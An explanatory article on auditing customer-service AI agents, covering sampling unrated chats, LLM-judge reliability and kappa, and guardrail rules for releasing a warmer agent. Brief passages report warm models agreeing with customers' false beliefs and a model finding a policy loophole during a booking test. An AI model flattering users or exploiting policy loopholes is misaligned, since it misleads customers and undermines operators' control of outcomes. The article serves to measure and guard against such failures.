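People should check a random sample of all contacts, including those with no rating and those in which the customer stopped replying, because rated chats can be badly unrepresentative. *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (Hong and Potteiger, 2026) examined 8,880 service contacts at a consumer-goods company, of which only 6% had a rating. Those ratings averaged 3.62 out of 5, but a language model's estimates of satisfaction for all contacts averaged 2.91. The model's estimates could be wrong, but a gap that large is a good reason to look at the unrated contacts.

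If rated chats are scarce, the company can audit all of them plus a random sample of the rest, then weight each group by its share of all chats. Suppose 6% of chats have a rating, and auditors find that the agent resolved 85% of those and 68% of the unrated ones. The overall resolution rate is 0.06 × 85% + 0.94 × 68%, or 69%. An audit of rated chats alone would have overstated it by 16 percentage points.

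A warm tone can also influence auditors, so they should determine the outcome from the payment and order records before reading the transcript, and they shouldn't see the customer's rating. They still need the transcript to judge whether a refusal was clear and whether the agent promised something that isn't in the records. To check whether its definitions are precise enough, the company can have two people independently audit some of the same chats. If they often disagree, the company needs to rewrite the definitions before comparing agents.

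### What LLM judges can and can't check

An LLM judge can review chats that people have no time to audit. It needs the agent's tool calls and the company's policy as well as the transcript, because the transcript-only judge in Bodhwani and colleagues' tests couldn't tell successes from failures. Anthropic recommends using a separate judge for each question, which makes a sympathetic apology less likely to influence the verdict on whether the customer got a refund. It also recommends letting each judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks information.

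AI judges may assess facts more reliably than feelings. In *Helping Customers in Distress*, Atreya, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested an agent at the British bank NatWest that sorts reports of fraud, scams and disputed payments. Experts chatted with the agent and answered yes-or-no questions about it, and GPT-4.1 also assessed the conversations. GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts 79% to 92% of the time on criteria such as factual accuracy, relevance and rule compliance, but only about 60% of the time on empathy and the potential for frustration.

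Agreement on empathy isn't always low. In the Taobao study, Wang and colleagues found about 95% agreement between a person and an LLM when both scored workers' empathy from 1 to 3. Clearer instructions or a narrower range of replies might explain the difference. Atreya and colleagues don't report how often their experts agreed with one another, so the experts may also have understood empathy differently. People can judge similar qualities consistently, as Ng and colleagues found when three people scored how fairly an agent had treated customers in 200 conversations.

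Percentages of agreement can also mislead. If a person and a judge each answer "yes" for 90% of chats at random, they will agree 82% of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. When half the answers are "yes", 60% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.2. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) proposes comparing the kappa between an AI judge and people with the kappa between people, which averaged 0.80 on its 1,994 items. A company could set the same target, using its own auditors as the standard.

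Judges also make predictable mistakes about sentiment. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a customer wrote, "Hello, why can I not use the red envelopes?" The model scored the message as neutral, apparently because of the greeting, but the human reader noticed some annoyance. In another, the log was missing a screenshot and one of the worker's replies, and the human reader gave the worker credit for initiative but the model did not.

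Asking a model for more scores may not provide more information. Hong and Potteiger had a model separately estimate customers' satisfaction with the agent and with the outcome, along with other aspects of the contact. The scores correlated so strongly (0.84 to 0.94) that combining them predicted customers' ratings no better than a single overall score did. A separate "outcome satisfaction" score therefore can't replace checking the outcome.

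A judge is better used to find promises. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) reports a test on 522 support cases, in which a judge and human annotators checked whether summaries were true and included what the agent had promised to do. The judge matched an expert's answers better than the annotators did on almost every measure, and worked about 15 times faster. A company could have a model list every promised refund, then use ordinary software to look for each one in the payment records.

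The audit can also correct the judge's overall count. Let q be the share of chats that the judge marks as resolved, s the share of truly resolved chats that it marks correctly, and f the share of unresolved chats that it wrongly marks as resolved. The true resolution rate is

r = (q − f) / (s − f).

Suppose the judge marks 80% of a plain agent's chats as resolved, and the audit shows that it passes 95% of the chats that were truly resolved (s) and 40% of those that weren't (f). The true resolution rate is then about 73%. If the judge also passes 80% of a warm agent's chats, the two agents look equally good. But if apologies lead the judge to pass more unresolved chats, raising f to 50% for the warm agent, that agent's true rate is about 67%. The company therefore has to measure the judge's errors separately for each agent.

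### An example with a warm and a plain agent

Suppose a shop writes two sets of instructions for the same model, one warm and one plain. They differ only in tone, and both versions have the same tools and refund policy. The shop randomly assigns each customer to one version, keeps them on it if they return, and counts only the first contact about each problem.

In this invented example, auditors check 1,000 contacts per version. To keep the arithmetic simple, every customer gives a rating, the records are enough to judge every case, and neither version wrongly grants a refund.

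| | Warm, resolved | Warm, unresolved | Plain, resolved | Plain, unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 640 | 160 | 620 | 110 |
| Dissatisfied | 60 | 140 | 110 | 160 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 730 | 270 |

The warm agent has the better satisfaction score, 80% against 73%, and the worse resolution rate, 70% against 73%. Its satisfied but unresolved rate is 16%, compared with 11% for the plain agent. The approximate 95% interval for a rate p from n contacts is

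p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n),

which gives 13.7% to 18.3% for the warm agent and 9.1% to 12.9% for the plain one. The difference of 5 points has an interval of 2 to 8 points, so it is unlikely to be chance.

The warm agent's satisfied but unresolved rate was 5 points higher for two reasons. Customers with unsolved problems were more often satisfied with the warm agent (53%) than with the plain one (41%), and the warm agent left more problems unsolved. If it had left only 27% unsolved, as the plain agent did, its rate would have been 14.4%. So about 3.4 of the 5 points come from higher satisfaction among customers with unsolved problems, and 1.6 from the larger number of unsolved problems. This split is rough, because the two agents may have failed with different kinds of customers.

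The shop should plan the size of the test beforehand. The number of contacts needed per version to detect a difference d between two rates is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d².

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The shop needs about 730 contacts per version to distinguish 11% from 16%. Rates nearer 50% vary more by chance, so distinguishing a resolution rate of 70% from 75% takes about 1,250 per version.

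The test must be much larger when few customers leave ratings. If only 6% do, the shop needs about 12,200 contacts per version to get 730 ratings. A warm tone may also change who responds. The shop can get better data by inviting a random sample of customers to rate the service and sending reminders. It can measure resolution from its own records, whether or not the customer answers a survey.

The shop can make the same table using positive sentiment instead of a favorable rating. That version includes many customers who skip the survey, but it shows only whether they sounded happy.

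### A rule for releasing the warmer agent

It would be a mistake for the shop to release the warm agent just because satisfaction clearly rose and the 3-point fall in resolution could be due to chance. A small test can easily miss a serious drop, and as Schultzberg explains in *Better Product Decisions with Guardrail Metrics*, finding no evidence of harm doesn't show that there is none.

Schultzberg works at the streaming company Spotify, which uses a stricter rule for changes to its product. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, set out the mathematics. The company chooses at least one measure that it wants to improve and others, called guardrails, that mustn't get worse by more than a set margin. For the shop, the rule could be to release the warm agent only if both of these conditions hold:

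1. Satisfaction is reliably higher than with the plain agent.
2. The test rules out a fall in resolution of more than 2 percentage points.

In symbols, the second condition is

D − 1.645 × SE > −2 points,

where D is the warm agent's resolution rate minus the plain agent's, and SE is the standard error, a measure of how much D could vary by chance. The 1.645 leaves a 5% risk of accepting an agent whose true fall is as large as the margin. The table applies the rule to three possible results, assuming that satisfaction rose each time.

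| Contacts per version | Change in resolution | Likely range (90% interval) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −3.0 points | −6.3 to +0.3 | Keep the plain agent, or run a larger test |
| 8,440 | −3.0 points | −4.1 to −1.9 | Keep the plain agent |
| 8,440 | −0.5 points | −1.6 to +0.6 | Release the warm agent |

The rule needs a large test because 2 points is a small margin. If warmth doesn't affect resolution, about 6,100 contacts per version give an 80% chance of meeting the second condition. But the agent has to meet both conditions, and a good agent could fail either one by chance. Schultzberg and colleagues therefore divide the accepted 20% risk equally between them. Each condition then needs a 90% chance of success, which raises the requirement to about 8,440 contacts per version. Without such a correction, a harmless change with ten independent guardrails would have less than an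 11% chance of passing them all.

The margin is a business decision as much as a statistical one. For a shop with 10,000 contacts a month, a margin of 2 percentage points means accepting up to 200 more unresolved contacts a month in return for friendlier service. The shop should choose the margin before it sees the results. Rydberg (2026), in *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point*, warns that teams who wait will explain away any decline.

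Even a small margin can allow serious harm to a minority of customers. Suppose 5% of customers misunderstand the shop's policy, and the warm agent's resolution rate for them falls by 20 points. The overall rate falls by only 1 point, which is within the margin. Because warm models are more likely to agree with false beliefs, the shop should set a separate guardrail for requests it ought to refuse, and sample more of those chats.

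The shop should also keep comparing new versions with the original plain agent. If it compares each version only with the one before, resolution could fall by 2 points in each of five releases, or 10 points in total, without any release breaking the rule.

### Objections and practical limits

Agents and managers can manipulate resolution rates as well as ratings. They can close tickets early, split one problem into several easy ones, or refund everyone who complains. Measuring resolution by payment records instead of ticket status prevents early closing, and counting later contacts about the same order helps with splitting. The audit will show wrongly granted refunds if it includes cases where the refund should have been refused. Anthropic recommends that tests before launch also include both cases that call for an action and cases that don't, because an agent tested only on the former may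 learn to take that action too often.

Some problems also don't appear in records. The hotel guest in Ng and colleagues' simulation wanted to know why staff couldn't turn off the shower, and no payment record would show whether anyone explained why. The expected outcome can be wrong too. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test that Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" by finding a loophole in the policy that gave the customer a better result. Auditors should read a sample of apparent failures as well as apparent successes, and correct the definitions when they find a case like this.

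Another objection is that companies should care about satisfaction and effort for their own sake. A customer who gets her $60 back after an hour of repeating herself has reason to be annoyed. EMARKETER's *AI customer service resolves issues but fails to build brand loyalty* describes a survey by Gladly, a customer service software company, in which 88% of American adults who had used AI support said it solved their problem, but only 22% said they preferred the company afterward. That gap is a reason not to measure resolution alone, though it doesn't show that the other customers had a bad time, since fixing a mistake may not make anyone like a shop more than before. The release rule requires satisfaction to rise, and the shop could add a guardrail for effort, such as how often customers have to repeat information or ask for a person.

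The procedure is also slow and expensive. If an auditor needs six minutes per contact, checking 8,440 contacts for each of two versions would take almost 1,700 hours. Software can do most of this by comparing refunds, cancellations and deliveries with what customers requested, so people only need to check a sample and the cases where the records are unclear. Waiting for refunds to arrive still takes weeks, and a company with few customers may have to accept a wider margin of error or a longer test.

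Testing with simulated customers can catch some failures before the wait begins. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 tasks based on real failures and running each several times, because an agent that succeeds 75% of the time has only a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row. If the warm version passes, the shop can offer it to a small share of customers and withdraw it early if resolution clearly falls. Bodhwani and colleagues recommend a new full audit when something relevant changes, such as the LLM judge or the agents being compared, or when two agents' scores are too close for the judge to tell them apart. The shop doesn't need to repeat the full audit every month.
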